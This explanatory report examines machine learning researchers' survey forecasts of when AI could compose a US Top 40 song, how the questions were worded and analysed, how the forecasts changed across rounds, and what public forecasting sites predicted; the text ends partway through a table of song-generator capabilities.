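# Expert forecasts of an AI-written Top 40 hit, and what happened

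## What were researchers asked about an AI writing a Top 40 hit?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), machine learning researchers estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the survey series with academic collaborators since 2016. Every published round has included the Top 40 milestone, for which respondents estimate when an AI system could compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the upper part of the country's main song chart. A companion item, the Taylor Swift milestone, is about when an AI system could produce a song that listeners would take for a new one by a particular artist.

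The survey team chose respondents for their work in machine learning, not for any knowledge of the record business. For the first round, project leader Katja Grace and her co-authors wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the field's leading venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) took part, in May and June 2016. In the summer of 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 responded (17%). In October 2023 it added four more venues, and 2,778 people responded (15%). Both response rates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) mentions a fourth round, run in 2024, whose results were still to come.

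To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each respondent a few milestones chosen at random, so far fewer people considered the songs than took the survey. There were 32 milestones in 2016 and 39 in 2023. In 2016, 38 people answered the Top 40 item and 41 the Taylor Swift item. In 2023 each respondent got four tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. Grace points out that the small numbers don't mean people skipped questions, since the questions were assigned at random. That addresses one worry about bias, but 38 is still a small sample, and the team split it between two forms of the question.

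Some respondents got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The rest got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two forms are logically equivalent, since each takes three points from the same curve of probability against time, but people answer them differently, which affects the forecasts considerably.

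### The wording of the two milestones

In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the Top 40 milestone is "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40 ..." The Taylor Swift milestone is "Produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", for example one that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift." The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeats both items word for word, and Grace and colleagues report that the 32 tasks common to the 2022 and 2023 surveys were identical. Any change in the answers between rounds is therefore not due to new wording.

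Both items depend on the word "feasible", which appears in the question above the list. AI Impacts told respondents to count a task as feasible if any of the "best resourced labs" could get a system to do it within a year if the lab chose to. It then told them to "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." A task can therefore be feasible when nobody has done it and nobody plans to. For example, if the richest labs all stayed out of music because they expected lawsuits from record companies, that would be no reason to give a later date. The definition also puts feasibility earlier than the first working system, by up to a year if a lab starts at once and by longer if no lab tries.

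The phrase "good enough to reach" sets a standard of quality, measured by a chart, and does not require anyone to release the song. The list uses the same construction for a novel "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" and for poker played "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Items that call for a direct contest are worded differently. The Go item is to "Defeat the best Go players", and the running item is to "Beat the fastest human runners" with a robot body.

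A song's chart position depends only partly on its quality. A famous singer helps, and so does a label with money to spend on promotion. The same recording might go straight into the Top 40 under Taylor Swift's name and not chart at all under an unknown one, and the question's wording doesn't settle whether such a song is good enough. A fair compromise is to read the question as assuming the sort of release that a typical Top 40 song gets, but respondents may have imagined something else.

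Taken literally, the item requires only "a song", so a system could meet it by producing ten thousand songs of which one is good enough. The item doesn't forbid a person from picking out that one, and it is unclear how many songs the person may choose from. At some point, the result depends more on that person's skill at choosing than on the system's skill at writing songs. The item also sets no success rate. By contrast, the mathematics milestone on the same list is to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", and the one on the video game StarCraft 2 has a threshold of "at least 50% of the time".

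The terms "complete song" and "audio file" mean that the system has to produce a finished recording, so writing a tune or a lyric for people to perform doesn't qualify. For nearly all of the Top 40, that requires a convincing sung or rapped vocal, so the milestone is as much about sound as about composition. The item doesn't limit what goes into the system, so a person could supply the words or describe the style and mood. A recording with a human's words would still count as complete because the condition is about output, although one could object that the system hasn't composed the whole song. The item also leaves open whose name goes on the release, so a known artist could present the song as their own, and the public wouldn't have to know that a machine made it.

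In this report, a song is AI-generated if a model produced the main vocal and the music, even if a person wrote the lyrics and chose the best of many takes. It is AI-assisted if people sang and played it and used AI tools for part of the work, such as cleaning up an old recording. Only an AI-generated song can meet the Top 40 milestone. If a producer writes and plays a backing track, sings over it, and has a model turn the vocal into another singer's voice, the song is AI-assisted because the model did not produce the music.

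### What "US Top 40" refers to

No current Billboard chart has the name "US Top 40". The usual meaning is the first 40 places of the Hot 100, the weekly song ranking from the trade magazine Billboard. The Hot 100 combines what people stream, what they buy and what they hear on the radio. Luminate's *Equivalent weighting* gives the current arithmetic (Luminate supplies the data for the chart). Everything becomes an equivalent number of song sales:

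units = sales + premium streams ÷ 100 + ad-supported streams ÷ 250 + programmed streams ÷ 400 + radio audience ÷ 700

Premium streams come from paying subscribers. In programmed streams, the service rather than the listener picks the song. A download or a physical single counts as one sale.

A hypothetical song with 8 million premium streams, 5 million ad-supported streams, a radio audience of 14 million and 3,000 downloads in one week would earn 80,000 + 20,000 + 20,000 + 3,000 = 123,000 units. Until the end of 2025, the divisors for the two main kinds of stream were 125 and 375, so the same streams would have earned about 77,000 units instead of 100,000. Relix's *Billboard Charts to Increase Streaming Weight in 2026* dates the switch to the charts of January 17, 2026. Each chart covers Friday through Thursday, and trackten notes in *how does the Hot 100 even work?* that this gives artists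 who want to chart a reason to release on Fridays.

A song can enter the chart on streams alone, with no radio play. A determined group of buyers can also help, because 1,000 downloads count as much as 100,000 premium streams. Since the chart is a ranking, the total a song needs depends on what else people are playing that week. The chart's method has also changed over the years since the first Hot 100 in August 1958, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. The survey item doesn't specify which year's chart the song has to be good enough for. Presumably it is the chart at the time, so a researcher in 2016 had to guess what people would like, and how the chart would be calculated, ten or twenty years later.

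Several other rankings have similar names but measure something narrower. Billboard's Pop Airplay chart, formerly called Mainstream Top 40, also has 40 places, but it counts only plays on pop radio stations. It fits the literal wording of the survey item, and a respondent could have had it in mind. A song can reach this chart only if radio programmers choose to play it, however often people stream it.

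Billboard also publishes sales charts for single genres, such as Country Digital Song Sales, which count only paid downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand purchases can put a song at number one. On the Hot 100, the same purchases would count as a few thousand units, a small fraction of the total for the invented song above. The iTunes ranking is narrower still, since it covers only sales in Apple's store. Apple updates it through the day, so a burst of buying over several hours can show up almost at once. A song can be number one on iTunes or a Billboard genre sales chart when hardly anybody has heard it, and neither position puts it in the US Top 40.

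### The chart reading and the capability reading

The milestone can be read in two ways. The chart reading requires an AI-generated song to enter the US Top 40, while the capability reading requires only that AI systems can produce songs good enough to enter, whether or not one has.

The wording fairly clearly favors the capability reading. "Good enough to reach" describes the song's quality rather than its chart performance. The definition of "feasible" supports the same reading. Respondents were meant to ignore whether any lab would choose to build the system, so it would be odd for the date to depend on whether a record label then chose to promote the song. The survey's organizers seem to have understood the question this way too. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* summarizes the two song items in terms of machines being able to "create top quality music" and doesn't mention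 a chart entry.

The chart reading is still understandable. A chart entry is public and easy to check, whereas people can disagree about whether a song that nobody promoted was good enough. The short labels in the published results also encourage this reading. Grace and colleagues list the item in their 2017 paper as "Generate Top 40 Pop Song", and the label in the figure for the 2023 round is just "Top 40 Pop Song". Anyone who has seen the graphs but not the questionnaire will naturally think of a hit.

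Some respondents may have thought of a hit too. The 2016 and 2022 questionnaires include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but only for the questions about human-level AI and about jobs; the list of tasks has only the definition of "feasible". Even the instruction may not have been enough. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint on the 2023 round, that some people took the question about automating all jobs to require adoption, "contrary to the question wording". This is one of several possible explanations they offer for a puzzling gap between two sets of answers, and they have no comparable evidence about the songs.

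The choice of reading matters because the capability and the chart entry can be years apart. Normally the capability should come first, and the entry may never follow. An entry is good evidence of the capability but doesn't quite prove it, since a song could get in because the public is curious about a machine's work or because somebody bought it in bulk. The lack of an entry is weaker evidence against the capability, as labels may refuse to release such songs and radio stations may refuse to play them, however good they are.

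It is hard to tell which reading each respondent had in mind. AI Impacts included an optional box for comments on how people had interpreted the task questions, but in 2016 the survey software showed it to only a small random share of respondents.

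## What did researchers predict in 2016?

In 2016, the researchers' median answers gave an AI-written hit an even chance by 2026 or by 2036, depending on which form of the question they got (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Thirty-eight people answered about the Top 40 milestone and 41 about the Taylor Swift milestone.

| Question form | What respondents estimated | Top 40 milestone | Taylor Swift milestone |
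|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 27.5% | 60% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 50% | 75% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 50 years | 90% | 99% |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 20 | 20 |

### The gap between the two question forms

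In this round, "within 10 years" meant by the middle of 2026. The group given the fixed-probabilities form had a median date of 2026 for a 50% chance of a Top 40 song, and 2036 for a 90% chance. The group given the fixed-years form had a median chance of 27.5% for 2026, 50% for 2036 and 90% for 2066. The two groups' dates were 10 years apart at 50% and 30 years apart at 90%.

With only about 19 people on each form, luck in who got which form could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the same thing happened across the survey. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that people consistently gave later forecasts when the question named the years. This happened for most of the tasks and occupations, and in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. For AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the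 median respondent expected an even chance in 40 years when the question named the probability, but gave a 30% chance within 40 years when it named the years. Grace and colleagues found the effect again in the 2023 round and still did not know which form is more accurate.

The Taylor Swift milestone is a partial exception. The fixed-years group gave it a 60% chance by 2026, compared with 50% from the other group. The fixed-years group's even-odds date therefore falls before 2026, but the exact year is unknown because the form didn't include a shorter period. For 2036, the fixed-years group gave the lower estimate, 75% compared with 90%.

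The choice of form also affected how the results sounded to the public. In a blog post that September, Grace (2017) wrote that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years, depending on the form, though both counts include tasks with a median of exactly 50%. The Top 40 milestone is only in the larger count, while the Taylor Swift milestone is in both. The post lists "the near-obsoletion of musicians" among the things forecast soon. That goes well beyond either milestone, since a system could produce one good enough song and leave most musicians in work. The chart in the post used only the form that gave earlier dates.

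AI Impacts was more cautious on its music page, where it says that most machine learning researchers expect machines to make top quality music by 2036. This fits the fixed-probabilities answers and the 75% for the Taylor Swift milestone. The fixed-years answers for the Top 40 milestone support it only weakly, because the median chance by 2036 was exactly 50%.

### How the paper combined the answers

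The 2017 paper gives 11.4 years for the Top 40 milestone (late 2027, counting from the survey) and 10.8 years for the Taylor Swift milestone (early 2027). The figure for a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list is 33 years. The paper's table calls these figures medians, which Grace understands to mean the point at which a combined forecast reaches 50%, rather than the middle respondent's answer.

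Grace and colleagues started by turning each person's three answers into a curve. Each answer pairs a date with a probability, so it is a point on a graph, and the curve fills in that person's probability for every other date. The team used gamma curves, a standard family that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. Two numbers determine a gamma curve: the shape, which affects how long it stays low before rising, and the scale, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, the team chose the pair that made this total as small as possible:

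total miss = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the probability the person gave for time t₁, and F(t₁) is the height of the curve at that time. The team could then combine every respondent's curve, regardless of which form the person answered. They averaged the heights at each year and took the year at which the average reached 50%.

Suppose two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, get different forms of the question. Ana gets the fixed-probabilities form and answers that there is a 10% chance within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Ben gets the fixed-years form and answers that there is a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 75% within 50. A gamma curve fits each set of answers to within about one percentage point. Ben never gave a 50% date, but his curve reaches 50% at about 31 years.

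| Years from the survey | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 48% |
| 16 | 80% | 22% | 51% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 30 | 99% | 48% | 74% |

The average crosses 50% just before year 16, so the combined forecast is about 16 years. Averaging the two 50% dates instead would give about 20 years. The combined forecast is closer to Ana's date because she is more confident. Most of her probability falls within two decades, while Ben's is spread over more than half a century.

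Something similar may have happened with the Top 40 milestone, since 11.4 years is much closer to the ten years from one form than to the twenty from the other. But that can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the two groups' medians gives about 39% at ten years and 70% at twenty, which would put the 50% point between 13 and 14 years. The actual figure is earlier, probably because some respondents gave near dates a much higher chance than the median respondent did, and very high answers raise an average more than they raise a median.

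The averaging had the opposite effect on the Taylor Swift milestone. Both groups' medians were at least 50% at ten years, but the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 10.8 years, presumably because some respondents gave very low probabilities. The paper's two dates are therefore only about seven months apart, although the fixed-years medians for the two songs are far apart.

### How much the method matters

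Respondents typed in numbers and never saw the curves fitted to their answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a gamma curve can match two of a person's answers exactly but generally not all three. Using data from the 2023 round, he found that the worst curves match two answers but are far off the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecasts hardly changed.

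The averaging step matters more. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the 2016 answers in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers as before, but then drew a single curve using the median shape and the median scale. They preferred this method because outliers affect it less and some evidence suggests it gives more accurate forecasts.

For some tasks, the two methods give very different dates from the same answers. The original method gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by early 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' method gave late 2033. For the best-selling novel, the date moved from 2049 to 2059. A similar ten-year shift would move the Top 40 date from 2027 to about 2037. The difference is sometimes smaller, and for AI that outperforms workers at every task, the new date was about three years earlier. The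 11.4-year figure is one of several reasonable summaries of the answers, and it is less precise than the decimal place suggests.

### How much respondents disagreed

The timeline in the 2017 paper shows a range around the Top 40 date, from the year when the combined curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. This range reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. It could be wide because everyone was very unsure of the date, or because each person was sure of a different date.

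The median of 27.5% is probably the midpoint between two middle answers, such as 25% and 30%, since few people would write 27.5% themselves. With about 19 respondents, replacing one or two of them could have moved the median by several points.

Other questions give better evidence of disagreement. In 2016, the combined forecast for when AI would outperform workers at every task was 30 years away for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Zhang and colleagues later matched new answers with old ones for 27 people who had answered that question on the fixed-probabilities form. In 2016, the median time these people gave for a 50% chance was 47 years, but the mean was 453 years, so at least one of them must have answered in the thousands. This is a good reason to average probabilities, which can't go above 100%,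 instead of years.

Researchers can disagree widely even on a narrower question. Adamczewski looked at 2023 estimates of the chance that AI could fully automate the job of retail salesperson within 20 years, and the middle half ranged from 30% to 90%. Researchers also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. According to AI Impacts, more than half of those asked in 2016 guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about human-level AI.

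### Why imitating a star came out ahead of writing a hit

The fixed-years group gave the Taylor Swift milestone more than twice the chance of the Top 40 milestone by 2026, which is odd. Swift's new singles usually reach the Top 40, so a machine's song that experienced listeners can't tell from one of them should be good enough to reach it too. If so, the Taylor Swift milestone can't become feasible before the Top 40 milestone, and shouldn't get a higher probability.

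The argument does not always hold. A song by Swift may chart partly because of her name, so a perfect imitation of one of her weaker songs could meet the imitation milestone without meeting the Top 40 one. The item also names Swift only as an example, so a lab could choose an artist who is easier to copy, perhaps a producer of instrumental electronic music, and avoid generating a voice.

Machine learning researchers may also have had a technical reason to expect AI to imitate an artist before it could write a hit. Their systems learn from examples, and an artist's back catalog provides examples of exactly what the system should produce. A lab can also test an imitation fairly easily by playing it to listeners alongside the artist's real songs. Writing next year's hits is harder because tastes change and plenty of songs that sound like hits never become popular. This is a guess about what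 respondents had in mind.

When the survey asked for years, the two songs had the same medians of 5, 10 and 20 years, which doesn't support this explanation. But this is only weak evidence against it, because people seem to have favored round numbers. Four other tasks had the same three medians, including beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. When the survey fixed the years and asked for probabilities instead, the ten-year medians for the two songs and these four tasks ranged from 20% to 65%, so the round numbers could easily hide a real difference between the songs.

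Each person was asked about four random tasks, so only about four of the 38 people who considered the Top 40 milestone would also have seen the Taylor Swift one. The ordering therefore comes from comparing the answers of two small, mostly different groups, and a few unusually optimistic or pessimistic people in either group could have produced much of it.

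## How did the forecasts change after 2016?

Machine learning researchers forecast the Top 40 milestone in three later surveys, one by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 and the ESPAI rounds of 2022 and 2023. Respondents in later surveys generally expected a shorter wait. Much of the shortening is due to time passing, and the changes in the Top 40 forecast that the survey teams tested could easily be due to chance.

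The table gives the point at which each survey's combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, using the original method of averaging everyone's curves.

| Survey | Fieldwork | People asked about the Top 40 milestone | Top 40: years from survey | Top 40: date | Taylor Swift: years from survey | Taylor Swift: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 38 | 11.4 | late 2027 | 10.8 | early 2027 |
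| Zhang and colleagues | Sept.–Oct. 2019, March 2020 | 25 | about 8 | start of 2028 | not asked | not asked |
| ESPAI 2022 | summer 2022 | perhaps 90 | graph only | graph only | graph only | graph only |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | about 250 | 10 at most | 2033 at the latest | about 5 at most | 2028 at the latest |

The last two rows are vague because Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 dates for the songs on graphs without printing the numbers. The limits for 2023 come from their text. The figure of 90 people for 2022 is an estimate that assumes each of the 738 respondents considered four of the 32 tasks.

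Dates from different rounds are comparable only if the method is the same. The 2016 answers alone have produced at least three dates for a Top 40 song. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, includes a table of the survey milestones. It gives 2026 for both song milestones, which matches the medians from the fixed-probabilities form. The original combined forecast gives late 2027. Zhang and colleagues got late 2038 when they drew a single curve from the median shape and scale. Comparing that last date with a figure from the 2023 round that used the original method would show a large change even if nobody had changed their mind.

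### The 2019 survey asked for a real hit

Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences. They got 524 responses and used 296 for the forecasts. Most of the survey ran from September 16 to October 13, 2019, but a technical error had left some questions out of part of it, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. Each person considered three milestones. The Top 40 item went to 14 people on the fixed-probabilities form and 11 on the fixed-years form.

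In 2019 the team changed the milestone from a song "good enough to reach" the US Top 40 to one "that reaches the US Top 40". They also asked when it would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. They wanted milestones whose outcome anyone could check. This is the only one of the four surveys in which the question is clearly about a song actually reaching the chart, so its forecasts are the fairest to compare with the actual charts.

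The periods on the fixed-years form also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, so ten years went from the shortest period to the longest. People may give the same period a higher probability when it is listed last than when it is listed first, because they tend to spread their answers over the range they are offered. The list of milestones no longer included the Taylor Swift item, so there is no 2019 forecast for it.

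| Measure | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: median years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2 |
| Fixed probabilities: median years until a 50% chance | 10 | 5.5 |
| Fixed probabilities: median years until a 90% chance | 20 | 12.5 |
| Fixed years: median chance within 10 years | 27.5% | 60% |
| Combined forecast, average of all curves: 50% date (25% to 75% range) | late 2027 (2020 to 2043) | start of 2028 (2023 to 2042) |
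| Combined forecast, median shape and scale: 50% date (25% to 75% range) | late 2038 (2031 to 2048) | early 2031 (2026 to 2037) |

The date in the combined forecast hardly moved with the original method, while with the newer method it came almost eight years closer. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues include the Top 40 song among the milestones about which researchers had become more optimistic, but that conclusion depends on using the newer method, which they preferred.

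They also argue from the new wording. A song has to be possible before it can be achieved, so asking about achievement should produce later dates than asking about feasibility. If the 2019 date is nevertheless earlier, they write, "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed". This argument is sound for one person answering both questions carefully, but much weaker for two small groups of different people, because the second group could have been more optimistic all along. Respondents may also not have thought much about the difference between a song that could chart and one that does.

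If the 2019 dates had been later, it would have been even less safe to infer that researchers had become more pessimistic about the technology, because they might instead have thought that labels and radio stations would hold the song back. AI Impacts left the 2019 survey out of its own series of comparisons for a similar reason. It says the survey team reworded so many questions that much of the 2019 data is "not directly comparable" with the 2016 or 2022 data, and notes that wording had strongly affected answers before.

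### Time passing, changed minds and chance

A forecast can seem to move for three reasons, and the numbers from 2016 and 2019 show how to tell them apart.

First, the wait gets shorter as time passes, even if the expected date stays the same. Someone who always expected the milestone in late 2027 would have said "11.4 years" in mid-2016 and "8 years" in fall 2019, a wait 30% shorter. The original combined forecast changed in almost exactly this way. Zhang and colleagues put the gap between the surveys at 3.35 years, and 11.4 minus 3.35 is about 8. So the shorter wait in the first table is not evidence of growing optimism.

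The fixed-probabilities medians need the same correction. The wait for a 50% chance fell from 10 years to 5.5, which moved the date from mid-2026 to spring 2025. About three-quarters of the drop in the wait is just the time that passed between the surveys. On the fixed-years form, the ten-year period ended in 2029 instead of 2026. A straight line between the 2016 group's answers for 2026 and 2036 gives about 35% for 2029, so the comparable rise is from 35% to 60%. That rise is still large, but the change in the list of periods might matter most here.

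Forecasters can change their views even if their predicted date stays the same. The 2016 combined curve reached 25% in 2020, so it gave a chance of roughly 20% that the milestone would arrive before the 2019 survey. A forecaster with this curve who concluded in 2019 that the milestone had not been met should rule out that 20% and scale up the rest. The new 50% point is then where the old curve reached 60%, which is probably in the early 2030s. A group that still said 2028 in 2019 had therefore become slightly more optimistic than its earlier curve implied. This conclusion depends on the fitted curve being about right in its first few years, where survey answers are least informative.

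The second reason is that people change their minds. The best way to test this is to ask the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents, but only five answered the Top 40 item both times, four on the fixed-probabilities form and one on the fixed-years form. Among the four, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 15 years to 12.5, but the corresponding date moved slightly later, from mid-2031 to spring 2032. The fifth person gave a 20% chance within ten years in 2016 and a 10% chance within ten years in 2019, though the second period ended three years later.

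These five people's forecasts don't show the increase in optimism seen between the two larger groups. Their combined date barely changed with the original method (from spring 2032 to fall 2032) and moved more than five years later with the newer one (from late 2026 to spring 2032). The harder wording could explain the later dates, and five people are too few to establish anything. Still, their answers leave open the possibility that the 2019 survey reached more optimistic people, rather than that experts had become more optimistic.

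The third reason is sampling noise, which Zhang and colleagues checked for with a randomization test. They measured the gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves, then repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two surveys and measured the gap again. If the survey year makes no difference, the real gap should look like a typical shuffled one. It did for the Top 40 milestone, where about 59% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. Chance could therefore easily produce a shift of almost eight years between groups of 38 and 25 people.

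This is because the individual answers varied widely. In 2019, the 14 people on the fixed-probabilities form estimated that it would take between 2 and 100 years to reach a 50% chance. The middle half of the answers ran from 3.5 to 20 years, and the mean was 18.6 years, more than three times the median. One person thought it would take 500 years to reach 90%. When answers vary this much, the median depends on who happens to be in the middle. The test was too small to detect anything but a very large change, so it doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same.

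### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

ESPAI returned to the original wording and periods in 2022 and kept them in 2023, so these two rounds are much easier to compare with each other than with the 2019 round. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 survey began with a pilot on October 11 and ended on October 24. The team paid half of the pilot group to see whether that helped, then offered everyone $50.

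In their abstract, Grace and colleagues report the result for the other song, with at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. The combined forecast in 2016 had already reached 50% in early 2027, so the newer result need not be a response to the AI boom of 2023. If the 2016 date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen from 10.8 years to a little over three by October 2023. "By 2028" is consistent with the date staying the same, slipping by a year or moving earlier.

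The text of the 2023 paper gives only a loose limit on the forecast for the Top 40 milestone. Grace and colleagues name the six tasks expected to take more than ten years, such as wiring a new house and proving publishable theorems, and the Top 40 song isn't one of them. Its 50% date was therefore 2033 or earlier, which is also consistent with no change since 2016.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is better documented. Grace and colleagues compared the 50% answers from the two rounds using a test that drops the most extreme answers before averaging, so that a few people who write "1,000 years" don't determine the result.

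| Milestone | How much earlier in 2023 | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 2.64 years | 1.24 years later to 6.52 years earlier | 0.17 |
| Taylor Swift | 2.38 years | 0.45 years later to 5.22 years earlier | 0.10 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if opinion had not really changed. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both intervals include a small move in the other direction as well as important moves of five or six years. The best guess is that respondents had become somewhat more optimistic about both songs, by similar amounts, but the data are too weak to confirm either change.

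Part of these differences may also be due to the roughly 14 months between the surveys. If the figures compare years from each survey to the milestone, rather than calendar dates, a respondent who predicted the same date both times would appear to have moved their forecast 1.2 years earlier. The predicted dates would then have moved earlier by about 1.4 years for the Top 40 milestone and 1.2 years for the Taylor Swift milestone.

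The other tasks help here, because noise in single items tends to cancel out over many of them. Grace and colleagues found that the combined dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. On average, the date moved 1.0 year earlier. Since 14 months had passed in the meantime, the average wait shrank by about 2.2 years. Researchers seem to have become more optimistic in that period, and there is no particular reason to think that music was an exception.

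A change in who answered could produce the same pattern. The 2023 round recruited from four more publication venues and offered payment, and either change might have brought in people with different views. To check the effect of the new venues, Grace and colleagues looked only at respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues used in 2022. In the comparisons they made, this group had very similar opinions to the full sample. The effect of the payment is harder to rule out, although it isn't obvious why it would attract people who expect AI songs sooner.

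Results from the 2024 round, which was still to come when Grace mentioned it, would be useful here because they are from the same series and a later stage of the technology. Public forecasting sites offer more recent expectations, but they cover different events and have different participants.

### Public forecasts of a chart hit

Forecasting sites let anyone estimate the chance of an event. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities, while people trade on the outcome with play money on Manifold and real money on Kalshi. Each question has a rule for how it will be resolved. Nearly all the questions on AI songs use the chart reading, but their rules differ on what makes a song AI-generated.

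The largest of these questions is Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20 of the Billboard...*, which covers the Hot 100 up to the end of 2026. In August 2026, 911 forecasters gave it a 26% chance. The chance of a Top 40 entry by the same deadline must be at least as high, because any song in the top 20 is also in the Top 40. The site lists YouTube's December 2025 announcement that it intended to withdraw its data from Billboard's charts as one factor lowering the probability. The withdrawal could change which songs chart, regardless of their quality.

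Forecasts of an "AI-created" hit depend heavily on what counts as AI-created. A reader raised this in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that ran a forecasting contest including this question. The reader asked whether the term would cover a song by people but sung by an AI voice, AI lyrics that people rewrote and sang, or a human song with a few AI-made loops in the background. The reader's own estimate ranged from about 5% to 80% depending on the answer, which is wider than the difference between any two of the expert surveys.

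Smaller questions could have very different rules. Manifold's *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?* stood at 36% in September 2025, though only a handful of people had traded on it. It would count a song if AI had generated or "significantly assisted" at least half of the audio content, including melody and lyrics. A song that people sang and played from an AI-written tune might have qualified, although it could not meet the Top 40 milestone.

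At the other extreme, Manifold's *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* rules out any human singing, songwriting or production. A song with human lyrics would not count, though it could meet the survey's milestone. In February 2026 traders gave a 20% chance that such a song would reach the Top 10 in the first half of the year, and a month later they gave 9%. Only about five people were taking part, so a single bet could have caused the drop. Some of it would also be expected as the half-year ran down. The site split 100% across the four half-years of 2026 and 2027, which left no room for the song to arrive later or never, so the figures are better evidence of relative timing than of whether it would happen.

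Improve the News' *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?* collects forecasts from several sites and commentators. On Kalshi, the chance of an AI-generated song anywhere on the Hot 100 during 2026 was 45.4% on May 14. On June 1, Manifold gave a 13% chance of one reaching number one before 2027. The same page quotes the critic Aisha Harris, who predicted at the end of 2025 that a fully AI-generated song "that we are aware of" would enter the Hot 100 in 2026. Her qualification applies in practice to every question of this type, because none would resolve as "yes" if a label released an AI-generated hit as a human singer's work and nobody found out.

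| Event | Deadline | Probability | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on the Hot 100 (Kalshi) | end of 2026 | 45.4% | May 2026 |
| Top 20 (Metaculus) | end of 2026 | 26% | August 2026 |
| Number one (Manifold) | end of 2026 | 13% | June 2026 |

The probabilities fall as the target gets harder. A Top 40 entry by the end of 2026 is between the first two rows in difficulty, so a reasonable estimate of opinion in mid-2026 is a probability between a quarter and just under a half. This estimate is rough because the rows differ in crowd, month and definition of an AI-generated song.

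Metaculus' *By 2050, will at least 25% of Year-End Billboard Hot 100 songs...* (2022), a much longer-range question that opened in January 2022, asks whether AI will have "primarily composed" at least 25 of the 100 biggest songs in a year. That might also include songs that AI wrote and people recorded. The probability was 65% in December 2024, with 86 forecasters, and 67% in November 2025, a change too small to interpret.

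Manifold's *When will I mistake an AI-generated song for a popular human-created song...* tests capability instead of chart success. Each December, a helper picks five high-ranking Hot 100 songs that the question's author doesn't know. For each one, the helper uses a song generator, a system that turns a text prompt into a finished recording, to make a similar full-length song. The author listens to each pair and guesses which song is AI-generated, and a single wrong guess settles the question for that year. In December 2024, traders gave a 57% chance that the author would make a mistake by the end of 2025.

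This test is easier for AI to pass than it looks. Someone who guessed at random would get at least one of the five pairs wrong 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and a listener who was right about 90% of pairs would still make a mistake in 41% of years (1 − 0.9⁵). The author could also mistake a dull AI song for a dull human one, which would be little evidence of whether it could be a hit. The test is closer to the Taylor Swift milestone than to the Top 40 milestone, although the AI needs to fool only one listener once, and its imitation has to resemble a song rather than an artist's whole style.

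## What could song generators do when each forecast was made?

When researchers answered the first survey in 2016, no published system could produce a complete song as audio. The main methods for doing so were public by the 2022 survey. The first services that let anyone make a convincing full song opened between December 2023 and April 2024, soon after the 2023 survey closed.

| Survey | Dates | What published systems could do | What came next |
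|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May 3 to June 28, 2016 | Write melodies and chords as notes | "Daddy's Car", a pop song with a computer-written tune, and WaveNet, a generator of raw sound (September 2016) |
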